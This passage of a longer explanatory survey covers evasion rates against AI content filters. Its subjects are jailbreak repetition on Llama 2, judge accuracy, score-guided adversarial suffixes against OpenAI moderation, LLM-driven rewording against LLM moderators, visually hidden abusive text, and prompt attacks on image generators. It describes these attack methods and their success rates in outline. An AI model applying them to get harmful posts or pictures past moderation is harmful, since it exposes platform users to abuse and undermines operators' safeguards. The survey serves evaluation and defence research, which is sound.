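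They then tested repetition alone, using a smaller version of Llama 2 and 160 requests from another study. They sent each request 50 times without rewording it, with the replies made more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The other study had reported 31% for one reply per request, and less than 60% for most of the 17 attacks it tried on that model, with about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

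Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary level of randomness. An LLM judge found that none of their 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 succeeded when each got one reply, but 25 succeeded at least once when each got 100. The experiment tested an outdated chatbot's refusals rather than a filter's blocks, but a fair test of rewording on any partly random system has to give the unaltered text as many tries as the reworded text.

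### Did the forbidden meaning survive?

A test of evasion should start from texts that the rules forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten of the 160 requests, which the other study had listed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly permissible. A filter that passes a permissible text makes no mistake, so including such texts inflates the success rate.

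The tester then has to check that the rewording kept the original meaning. Most attack programs check this only indirectly. As Gupta and colleagues note, they typically require a replacement word to be the same part of speech and use a language model to keep the sentence fluent. "Order expensive watches today" meets both conditions as a rewording of "Order cheap watches today", but it changes the meaning.

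Human judges can compare the two texts directly. Ideally, several people label each pair without knowing which attack produced it, and the tester reports how often they agreed. Human labeling is slow, so testers often let a model judge every pair and have people check a sample. "How many attempts do text moderation classifiers withstand?" covers the human validation of EvoHarmBench, and "How many attempts do the filters of image generators withstand?" covers a re-scoring of image attacks with human labels.

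An attack's measured success rate can depend largely on how the replies are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open chatbot models, with 50 requests per model. One attack translated the requests into less widely used languages. A keyword judge, which counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes in 150 cases. An LLM judge that also rated how specific and convincing the replies were counted four. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

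No simple correction would reconcile the two judges' counts, because neither is consistently higher. A trained classifier counted 94 successes for the translation attack, far more than the LLM judge did, but none for an attack that wrapped requests in fiction, where the LLM judge counted 56.

### Precision and recall of a judge

A judge can call a failed attempt a success or miss a real success. Precision is the share of the judge's reported successes that are real. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge finds. Both the reported successes multiplied by precision and the real successes multiplied by recall equal the number of real successes found, so

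reported rate = true rate × recall / precision.

Low precision inflates the reported rate, and low recall deflates it. If precision and recall are equal, the total is correct even though the judge may have mislabelled many individual attempts.

Suppose a judge correctly labels 95% of real successes and 95% of failures. A tester makes 2,000 attempts against a filter, and another 2,000 after the operator improves it.

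| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 (5.0%) | 20 (1.0%) |
| Real successes found | 95 | 19 |
| Failures called successes | 95 | 99 |
| Reported successes | 190 (9.5%) | 118 (5.9%) |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 50% | 16% |

The true success rate fell by 80%, but the reported rate fell by only 38%. The improved filter left fewer real successes but about as many false ones, which lowered the judge's precision. Measuring a better filter therefore requires a more accurate judge.

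The judge's errors may also depend on the system under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more real successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second.

False successes accumulate over a long search. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge who wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts will report it for 39.5% of targets after 50 independent attempts at each, even if no attempt succeeded. Missed successes do less damage in a long search, because if several attempts at a target succeed, the judge has several chances to notice, but they make evasion look slower than it was.

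Using the same judge to guide the search and to score the result adds another bias, because the search may find texts that fool the judge. Nguyen and colleagues disclose this overlap in two of their eight attacks and recommend an independent final judge where possible.

### Checking a published figure

A reader can test most published evasion figures with these questions:

- Is the rate a share of attempts, prompts or targets, and how many were there?
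- How many queries could the attacker spend on each target, and what was the success rate at smaller and larger budgets?
- Does the average number of queries include those spent on targets that never fell?
- Could the attacker change the wording after each answer, or did the tester run a fixed list once?
- How many replies or pictures did each prompt get, and did the unaltered text get as many?
- Were the original texts really forbidden, and who checked that the reworded ones kept their meaning?
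- How often was the judge wrong in each direction on a sample that people had labelled?

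## How many attempts do text moderation classifiers withstand?

Researchers started testing commercial moderation classifiers almost as soon as the tools became widely available. Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

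### Toxicity scorers, 2017 and 2018

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the insulting words in nine phrases from Perspective's demonstration website. In their test on February 24, 2017, the changes lowered the phrases' toxicity scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. The researchers could see the score after each try, but they didn't report how many tries they made, and nobody else checked that the changed phrases were still readable.

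The researchers also found that a change that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on the same word in others, so an attacker could collect these changes and reuse them. Perspective also made the opposite error, scoring harmless phrases as toxic. When the researchers negated insults, for example by rewriting a phrase to say that somebody was not stupid, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The classifier was evidently reacting more to particular words than to the meaning of the sentence.

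A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested seven hate-speech detectors from the research literature. They applied one simple automatic change to the spacing and vocabulary of every hateful text, without searching for the best edit or using feedback from the detectors. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The five detectors that worked on whole words scored between 0.36 and 0.79 before the change and 0.01 or less after it, so they caught practically nothing. The two that worked on sequences of characters fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The researchers judged the texts to be still readable but didn't test this on other people.

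Gröndahl and colleagues also resubmitted the nine disguised phrases from 2017 to Perspective. Eight now scored above 0.5 and the ninth scored 0.38, so Jigsaw had evidently updated the model. But the new change brought all nine below 0.40, Perspective's upper limit for calling a comment unlikely to be toxic.

*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) nevertheless reports that Perspective has not significantly improved since the 2017 study. That paper is about negated insults, whereas the 2018 retest was about misspelled ones, so the service may have improved on one weakness and not the other. This is hard to settle because, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version records. They cite a 2023 study in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts in a public collection as toxic than an earlier one. According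 to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service's last day is December 31, 2026.

### OpenAI's moderation model in 2024

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these studies to report attack success by number of requests. It tested text-moderation-007, a free OpenAI model for checking text. In February 2024, the model returned a score for each category of harm and flagged each category whose score was too high. The researchers ran an automated search, guided by these scores, for a short string of characters that would stop the flags when added to a harmful text. An attack succeeded if the service raised no flags. The harmful text itself stayed intact, so the researchers did not use a judge to check that it was still harmful.

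Two kinds of test were run on 574 harmful texts. One searched for a separate string to add to each text. The other searched for a single string that would work on any text, using 20 of the texts for the search and the other 554 for the final test. Each request could carry 32 texts and returned a score for each, so one request amounts to 32 queries. The length of the added string is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

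| Purpose of the string | Length | Requests | Queries | Texts with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text | 5 tokens | 10 | 320 | 83.8% |
| One text | 20 tokens | 10 | 320 | 91.4% |
| Any text | 5 tokens | 40,000 | 1,280,000 | 94.8% |
| Any text | 20 tokens | 2,000 | 64,000 | 99.2% |

For strings meant to work on any text, the shorter length made the search much harder, and 20 times as many queries didn't make up for it. A string that works on any text is also useful to people who copy it from someone else. Finding one takes 64,000 queries, compared with 320 for a string that works on a single text, so it requires fewer queries overall for anyone with more than about 200 texts to post.

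The success rates are somewhat inflated, because the service didn't flag 197 of the 574 texts (34%) even without an added string. Among the texts it did flag, the single-text attack succeeded on at least 75% with five tokens and 87% with 20. Excluding the unflagged texts hardly changes the 99.2% success rate.

Llama Guard, an open moderation model from Meta, was harder to fool with the short strings. After 320 queries per text, the attack had succeeded on 59% of texts using five-token strings and 87% using 20-token strings. Hayase and colleagues note that their strings look random, so a filter that rejects improbable text would catch them.

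OpenAI has since introduced a newer model, Omni-Moderation-Latest. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) included it in a test using disguised text that people can still read.

### Twelve rounds against LLM moderators

EvoHarmBench, which Jian and colleagues published in August 2026, comes closer to what someone selling watches on a forum would do than attacks that add gibberish to the end of a post, since a seller wouldn't want that in every advertisement. Its 5,002 posts come from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms and fall about equally into five categories: pornography; gambling and fraud; abuse; spam; and "traffic diversion", or advertising that steers customers to a contact outside the platform.

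One language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, plays the attacker. It starts with a written strategy for each of the 229 groups of similar posts and then repeats these steps for twelve rounds:

1. It rewords every post in the group according to the current strategy.
2. The LLM moderator under test passes or blocks each version and gives a reason.
3. The attacking model compares each version with the original and grades from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning survives.
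4. It studies the verdicts, reasons and grades and proposes a new strategy, which it keeps only if the group's score rises.

A post counts as a success if the moderator passes it and its grade is at least 3. Each post goes to the moderator about 13 times, counting the initial strategy. An average group has 22 posts, so its final strategy draws on roughly 280 verdicts.

Jian and colleagues also submitted the same posts without further rewording. The table compares the two results for seven leading models.

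| LLM moderator | Missed without rewording | Success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

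The numbers in the first column are high partly because these posts had already evaded one filter. After rewording, the moderators missed at least two-thirds of the posts they had initially blocked. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest unaltered posts, but it had lost that advantage after twelve rounds.

The moderators had instructions to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, to avoid blocking innocent users. This leniency probably raised the numbers in both columns, but it can't explain the difference between them, because both tests used the same instructions.

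Success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. The waiting-time model in "Why does trial and error find a way past a text filter?" produces a similar curve when some targets are much harder than others. But Jian and colleagues counted only the posts that passed under a group's current strategy. A user who kept the first version that passed would do at least as well, because changing strategy later wouldn't undo that success.

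### Where the moderators failed

Across the seven models, the attack succeeded on an average of 91.7% of pornographic posts, 89.8% of gambling and fraud, 82.2% of traffic diversion, 78.0% of spam and 62.5% of abuse. Jian and colleagues suggest that writers can evade moderation more easily on subjects with flexible or coded vocabularies. But the attack succeeded on 95.3% of abusive posts against six smaller open models, so abuse isn't inherently hard to disguise, and the larger models must be better at detecting it.

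A moderator's overall score can hide large differences between categories. Of the seven moderators, GPT-5.5 had the lowest miss rate on abuse (46.8%) and the highest on gambling and fraud (97.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a similar share of abuse (48.3%) but only 71.2% of gambling and fraud. An operator choosing between the two would therefore want to know which kind of post is more common on their platform.

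The attack's average success rate exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 groups, including some where the moderators had caught every unaltered post. In one such group, which promoted gambling platforms, the attack succeeded on 85.7% of posts after twelve rounds. In another, which directed readers to social media accounts, success rose from zero to 94.2%.

### How much depends on the attacker's model?

Jian and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to reword harmful posts because it was less cautious about doing so than the leading models. They then repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models doing the rewording.

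| Attacker's model | Success against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.29% |
| None (posts sent unaltered) | 37.1% |

Twelve rounds of rewording with Qwen3-32B worked barely better than sending the posts unchanged, and using GPT-5.5 worked much worse. GPT-5.5 refused, wrote a harmless version or returned a warning for 79% of requests. About 60% of the remaining requests succeeded, so its failure to comply seems to have mattered more than any lack of skill. However, the requests it accepted may have been easier.

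The new models also took over grading meaning, which complicates this comparison because Qwen3-32B may have been a stricter grader as well as a weaker writer. Still, a determined attacker can pick whichever model is most willing and able to help, so the DeepSeek result is the most relevant to an operator.

The reworded posts also got past moderators that the attack had never queried. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final versions developed against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, compared with 72.3% to 76.6% on the moderator they were developed against. That is still 14 to 21 percentage points more than those moderators missed without rewording. Someone who copied a reworded post from another platform would therefore succeed less often than by searching for a new wording, but wouldn't have to do the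 search.

### Small models and training on platform data

Small models cost less to run, which matters to a platform that checks every post. The attack succeeded on an average of 91.2% of posts against three small models, each tested in its original version and a specially trained one. Jian and colleagues trained the latter versions on 5,000 real, expert-labelled posts from the same five categories, half of them harmful.

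| Model | Original | Trained on platform posts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, and nearly all of its gain came from pornographic posts, where attack success fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. The training may well have improved how the models handled unaltered posts, but Jian and colleagues didn't publish that comparison for the small models. The models also trained on a fixed collection of posts. The section "What slows evasion, and what does it cost?" covers training on the attacks themselves.

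### Could people still read the posts?

The passing grade of 3 isn't very demanding. For a post with hidden contact details, it means a reader has to reason a good deal to recover them. The grading model is also given the original text alongside the new version, but a reader on the platform doesn't have the original.

To check the grades, two people judged whether reworded posts still conveyed the original harm, and a supervisor made the final decision. The sample came from all 13 moderators in the study and included 438 posts that had passed moderation.

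| Grade from the model | Posts | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 272 | 228 (83.8%) |
| Below 3 | 166 | 128 (77.1%) |

The paper describes a sample with 260 posts graded 3 or higher, which doesn't match the 272 in its results. The grader's precision was 83.8%, but its recall was only 64.0%, because it rejected many posts that people still recognised as harmful. It agreed with people on 60.7% of posts, while a grader that called every post harmful would have agreed on 81.3%.

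The leading models' true success rate could be lower than the reported 80.3%, although Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are conservative lower bounds. If 83.8% of the reported successes were real, the real ones make up about 67% of all posts. The 19.7% of posts not counted as successes either stayed blocked or passed with a low grade. Even if all of them passed and 77.1% were readable, they would add only about 15 percentage points. The true rate would lie between about 67% and 82.5%, assuming that the grader was as accurate for these seven models as for the whole sample. Even the lower figure is well above the 38.4% that the moderators missed without rewording.

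The test has other limits. The attack tuned each strategy on the same posts used to score it, so the strategy might do worse on new ones. All the posts are in Chinese, and users may disguise posts differently in other languages. The researchers also didn't measure false positives. A moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score, so the ranking doesn't show which model would work best on ordinary traffic.

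### Text that people read and filters miss

In a June 2026 study, Yang and colleagues tested readability on people rather than a model. They hid abusive sentences of up to ten words inside harmless reviews, using visual formatting that readers can see but text filters mostly fail to detect. In a first survey, 120 people compared 108 formats. In a second, 250 people looked for the hidden sentences in the best 21. The researchers kept the ten formats in which at least 80% of participants recognised the harmful content.

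The attacker then tried these formats in order of rank and stopped as soon as the filter passed the text. The results below are for the highest-ranked format, which 92% of participants could read. Each range covers five categories of harm.

| Filter | Caught unaltered | Caught in the top format |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Moderation-Latest (OpenAI) | 77.5–97.2% | 0–2.9% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 61.6–94.4% | 0.9–5.9% |
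| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 60.9–88.6% | 11.6–16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 74.6–97.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 89.1–100% | 2.3–4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 92.0–100% | 6.8–11.8% |

In Yang and colleagues' results, the lowest one-attempt evasion rate for any filter and category was 83.33%, for sexual content on Azure, which detected 16.67% of it. The paper describes this figure as "up to" 83.33%, but in many other cases the rate was 100%. With three attempts, evasion rates were as high as 100% using formats that at least 86% of participants could read, or at least 84% on platforms that don't allow highlighted text.

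The researchers ran the same abusive sentences through three older programs that change letters or words, much as the 2017 study did. The altered sentences got past Omni-Moderation-Latest only about 19% of the time and GPT-4o 8% to 10% of the time, and these figures include sentences that the filters would have missed anyway. Current filters seem to handle that kind of disguise fairly well, but this doesn't help them catch text whose visual arrangement carries the meaning.

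The participants knew that they were looking for harmful content, so people scrolling through reviews would probably notice it less often. But participants rarely saw harm where there was none. In control surveys with only harmless text, they reported it in about 3% of judgments. The readability figures describe the formats, based on a sample of texts that people read. Nobody checked every text that went to the filters.

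### Why the results differ

The table sets the studies side by side. Budgets are per text unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Feedback | Query budget | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Score | Not reported | Much lower score | 9 of 9 phrases |
| Gröndahl and colleagues, on Perspective | None | 1 | Score below 0.40 | 9 of 9 phrases |
| Hayase and colleagues, one text | Scores | 320 | No flag | 83.8–91.4% |
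| Hayase and colleagues, any text | Scores | 64,000 or 1,280,000 in total | No flag on new texts | 99.2% or 94.8% |
| Jian and colleagues | Pass or block, with reasons | About 13 | Passes, and a model grades the meaning 3 or higher | 80.3% on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Pass or block | 1 or 3 | Passes, in a format that people could read | At least 83.3% with 1, up to 100% with 3 |

Across these studies, success doesn't rise with the number of queries allowed. Yang and colleagues needed so few queries because they did most of their search beforehand, in surveys of 370 people that didn't involve a filter. The string that worked on any text also needed only one query per new text, but finding it took tens of thousands.

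Some of the remaining difference comes from the feedback attackers received. The scores from OpenAI's service let an automated search detect tiny improvements, which is how meaningless strings could get past the filter. The attacker in EvoHarmBench got no scores but was given a reason for every block, and so learned what had triggered it. An attacker told only whether a post passed or was blocked would presumably need more rounds.

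The tests also defined success differently. Hayase and colleagues added a string and left the harmful text intact, so none of their attempts failed because the meaning was lost. In EvoHarmBench, a disguise failed if the moderator caught it or if the grader could not make out the meaning, so 80.3% was harder to reach there than it would have been in the OpenAI test.

The studies also tested different filters. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while Jian and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on different texts in a different language. The higher evasion rates in the English study may therefore reflect weaker filters, a better disguise or easier targets. Perspective is the only filter tested in three of the studies, but Jigsaw kept retraining it, so even those studies didn't test the same model.

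## How many attempts do the filters of image generators withstand?

In 2023, researchers began counting how many attempts it took to get a forbidden picture from an image service. These services used much simpler filters then than they do now.

### The first measurements

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, built a program that rewords a blocked prompt and uses each pass or block to choose the next wording. They gave it 200 prompts for forbidden pictures and allowed up to 60 queries per prompt. In most of the tests, they attached one filter at a time to the open model Stable Diffusion. In the last, they attacked DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, which ran the company's own filter. The success rates count prompts that got past the filter. The final column shows how often a successful wording passed again when reused.

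| Filter | Original prompts blocked | Attack got past | Mean queries | Passed again on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in image check | 63% | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Image check for pornography | 75% | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
| Image check for unsafe pictures in general | 82% | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
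| DALL-E 2's own filter | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

The keyword list hardly slowed the attack. It failed on about a fifth of the prompts against the text classifier and on more than two-fifths against DALL-E 2. It is unclear from the paper whether the average number of queries includes those failures. If it does, an attacker needed about 43 queries per success on DALL-E 2 (24.49 divided by 0.5715) and about 25 against the text classifier.

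Yang and colleagues suggest that larger classifiers are harder to evade. The text classifier was by far the largest filter of known size, with 67 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But the two separate image checks don't fit this pattern, because the one with about 216,000 parameters took more queries to evade than the one with 2.3 million.

The attacker's use of feedback made a much larger difference. Against Stable Diffusion's built-in check, a brute-force search also succeeded every time, but it needed 1,094 queries on average, compared with 9.51 for the attack that used feedback. The researchers also tested a rule that blocked every non-English word. It raised the average by about four queries at most, and on a real service it would shut out everyone who writes in another language.

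OpenAI has since replaced DALL-E 2 several times over, so these figures are history.

### Why copied wording works better against a text filter

A frozen text filter normally gives the same result for the same prompt, whoever sends it, which is why the reuse rate was 100% for both text filters.

An image check examines the picture, and the generator draws a new one each time, so a wording that got through once may be blocked the next time. The first picture may have been a little less explicit, or the check may have misjudged it. In the tests above, reused wordings passed the three image checks about 70% of the time.

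That is a modest obstacle for someone copying a prompt, who needs 1.4 tries on average if each try has a 70% chance of passing. An image check is a bigger obstacle to someone searching for a wording that works, which took the program about 10 to 22 queries.

DALL-E 2's reuse rate of 100% suggests that its filter mainly checked the text. In *Exposing the Guardrails* (USENIX Security, 2025), Villa, Mirza and Pöpper concluded that DALL-E 2 filtered prompts with a blocklist, while DALL-E 3 has a language model revise them, partly to remove harmful content.

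A prompt that passes the filter again may not produce the same kind of picture, though. The SneakyPrompt study compared collections of pictures using FID, a distance that is smaller when two collections look more alike. Stable Diffusion's unfiltered forbidden pictures were at a distance of 113 from real photographs of the same kind, and pictures of cats and dogs were at 299. DALL-E 2's pictures were at 187 when the program first found a wording that passed and at 243 when the researchers reused it, which is closer to the figure for cats and dogs than to the one for Stable Diffusion. This suggests that some reused prompts passed the filter but no longer produced forbidden content, although the check is rough because FID also reacts to differences in style between generators.

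### Text filters and image checks side by side

Zhang and colleagues also tested two image checks in their experiment with 6,432 risky prompts, in which their keyword list outperformed a text classifier. Here are the shares of prompts that, without any rewording, still produced a forbidden picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Average of 14 categories |
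|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 67.6% | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | 2.1% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 1.3% | 26.1% | 24.7% |
| Image check for sexual content | 17.2% | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| Image check for other offensive content | 83.4% | 18.0% | 51.0% |
| All four together | 0.0% | 11.2% | 8.9% |

Each image check worked mainly on the subjects it was designed for. The check for sexual content stopped most pornography but almost no blood, and the other check did the reverse. Adding three more filters to the keyword list lowered the average only from 11.9% to 8.9%.

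Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to recognise in a prompt than in a picture, because a prompt tends to name them while a picture can show them in many ways. That holds for the filters tested here, but the keyword list was written specifically for these prompts. A modern image check can be stronger than a prompt check. In OpenAI's 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image check alone caught more of the violating pictures than the prompt check did.

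The researchers added five automated rewording attacks, and all five did better against the image checks than against the text filters. Combining the filters helped, but some attacks still succeeded.

### An audit of later claims

After the DALL-E 2 test, other researchers claimed high success rates against its successor, DALL-E 3, including 31.33% for one attack and 85.71% for another. In *RISE*, published in September 2026, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues at the AI security company White Circle set out to check such claims.

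Team members labelled about 1,300 generated pictures as explicit violations, borderline cases, or weak or absent violations. Only the explicit ones counted as successes. The team then tested the automated judges that earlier studies had used. The table shows the results for a sample of 189 pictures from DALL-E 3, of which people had labelled 53 as explicit nudity. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

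| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pictures it flagged (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% | 120 |
| Q16-CLIP | 27% | 57% | 110 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% | 11% | 24 |
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with White Circle's criteria | 67% | 70% | 55 |

On this sample, InternVL2 counted more than twice as many successes as people did, and NudeNet counted about a ninth as many. Gemini came close to the right total, although about a third of the pictures it flagged were mistakes. It also had an advantage over the others, because the team that supplied the labels had written Gemini's instructions and revised them after looking at its errors in trial runs.

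The human labels are also imperfect. The labellers' agreement on nudity, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.46 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They presumably disagreed mostly about borderline pictures.

Kharlapenko and colleagues then ran the earlier attacks again. The clearest result was for RPG-RT, the attack previously reported at 31.33%. The team sent 990 calls to DALL-E 3, each requesting one picture. RPG-RT's own judge scored 17 of the 33 starting prompts, or 52%, as successes. Gemini flagged three pictures from the same output as violating. Those came from at most three prompts, so the success rate per prompt was no higher than 9%.

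Other attacks did no better:

- SneakyPrompt and two later attacks still succeeded on 92% to 100% of prompts against older open models, close to their published figures. On DALL-E 3, none of the three produced a single violation that people confirmed.
- The team took 2,048 ready-made prompts from an attack called DREAM. About 0.8% succeeded on DALL-E 3 according to Gemini, and none did on GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model.
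- The team had to rebuild the attack behind the 85.71% claim from its published description. On an open model with lenient filters, that attack's own judge counted 55 successes in 75 prompts and Gemini counted five.

These reruns don't prove that all the original figures were wrong. OpenAI may since have blocked prompts that once worked, and the team notes that operators often do this. Some of the attacks depended on starting prompts or training data that their makers never released, so the reruns may have been weaker than the originals. The RPG-RT comparison avoids both problems because the two judges examined the same pictures.

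The team also showed how much an attack's success can depend on the operator's threshold. They attached OpenAI's moderation model to an open image generator and ran the same kind of attack at two thresholds. At a lenient threshold of 0.85, the attack produced 51 violating pictures in 1,444 calls, or one in 28. At a strict threshold of 0.05, it produced three in 1,550 calls, or about one in 517. The experiment didn't measure how many harmless requests the strict threshold would block.

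### How often White Circle's own attack succeeded

RISE is also the name of the team's attack, in which a freely available language model writes prompts and gradually improves its general approach by learning from the resulting images. The team tested it on DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and the image platform Leonardo.ai. The main tests concerned female nudity, which all four services prohibit.

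Each test began with a search of up to 2,500 calls. On three of the services, a second stage reused the best approaches from the search for up to 1,500 more calls. Each prompt got three calls and counted as a success if at least one of the three pictures was a violation, so the percentages are shares of prompts, not calls. The last column, which doesn't appear in the paper, divides three by the verified rate to give the number of calls per verified success.

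| Service | Stage | Budget in calls | Success, automated judge | Success, verified by people | Calls per verified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Search | 2,500 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 58 |
| DALL-E 3 | Reuse | 1,500 | 24.44% | 13.33% | 23 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 2,500 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 52 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Reuse | 1,500 | 15.80% | 9.47% | 32 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2,500 | 2.32% | 1.52% | 197 |
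| GPT-Image-2 | Reuse | 1,500 | 5.06% | 3.27% | 92 |
| Leonardo.ai | Search | 2,500 | 46.10% | 40.1% | 7 |

Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the successes that Gemini counted on DALL-E 3, but 87% of those on Leonardo.ai, where violations were common. The verified rates may still be somewhat low, because the reviewers mainly checked pictures that Gemini had flagged, and Gemini misses some violations.

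An attacker starting from scratch has to complete the search before reaching the higher rates of the second stage. If the team used both budgets in full, the two stages together took about 36 calls per verified success on DALL-E 3, 42 on Nano Banana 2 and 138 on GPT-Image-2. An attacker who got the finished approaches from someone else could start with the second stage.

These figures don't show how long a user who wants one particular picture would have to try. RISE could choose any scene that would count as a violation, so it could drop difficult scenes in favor of ones that worked. The paper also gives one rate for each stage instead of an evasion curve, so we don't know how many calls came before the first success.

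Some press reports simplified these results. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes the 13% in its headline to ChatGPT and describes it as a share of attempts. The figure is for DALL-E 3, and the rate for the newer GPT-Image-2 was 3.27%. The 13% is also the share of DALL-E 3 prompts for which at least one of three pictures violated the rules, so the share of individual pictures that did must be between 4.4% and 13.3%.

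### Other forbidden subjects

The ranking of the services depends on the subject. The team ran RISE on four more categories. There were too many flagged pictures to review, so the team corrected most of the automated rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision on a labelled sample. The table includes the verified rates for nudity for comparison.

| Subject | DALL-E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
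|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Nano Banana 2 produced pictures of self-injury for nearly half of the prompts, while DALL-E 3 did so for fewer than one in 100. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate for nudity by a wide margin, but its rate for hateful pictures was more than nine times its rate for nudity. An operator that reports only a figure for sexual content may therefore be reporting its most favorable figure.

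These rates are less certain than those for nudity, and small differences between cells mean little. The labellers agreed less often, with kappas between 0.24 and 0.38 on the DALL-E 3 pictures, and a success can depend on whether a red liquid looks like blood. Some of the corrections rely on a single labeller. The budgets also varied, from 1,000 to 1,572 calls for hate and suicide, and the team used a different language model to write the prompts for violence and self-injury on DALL-E 3.

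### Newer models did worse

OpenAI and Google released new image models after the original tests, and White Circle ran its attack on those too. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which cites the news site Startup Fortune, the attack produced nudity at a higher rate on both than on the models before them.

| Company | Earlier model | Newer model | Calls per success (arithmetic) |
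|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% | 32, then 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% | 92, then 38 |

The figures for the earlier models match the verified rates from the second stage of the original tests, so the new figures presumably measure the same thing. EURweb confirms that a prompt again counted as a success if one of three pictures broke the rules, but it doesn't give the budget or the number of prompts.

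The increase could be luck, since a search that happens to find a good approach early will do better than one that doesn't. When the team ran RISE repeatedly on its own test system, success rates ranged from about 3.7% to 5.6% by the automated judge. Both companies' rates more than doubled, which is a larger change than the variation between those runs. But commercial services may vary more than the test system did, and each newer model appears to have been tested only once.

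White Circle has two possible explanations, which Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* describes as unproven. A more capable model may be better at following unusual instructions, including an attacker's. The companies may also have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. The first explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' tests of eight open image models without filters, where the more capable models tended to produce forbidden pictures for a larger share of risky prompts.

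OpenAI reports a much lower figure for its new generation, 1.09% for Flare's sister model Sunburst. The two results are compatible because OpenAI used its own set of prompts with its own mix of subjects, while White Circle's attack adapted to the service's responses and allowed three attempts per prompt.

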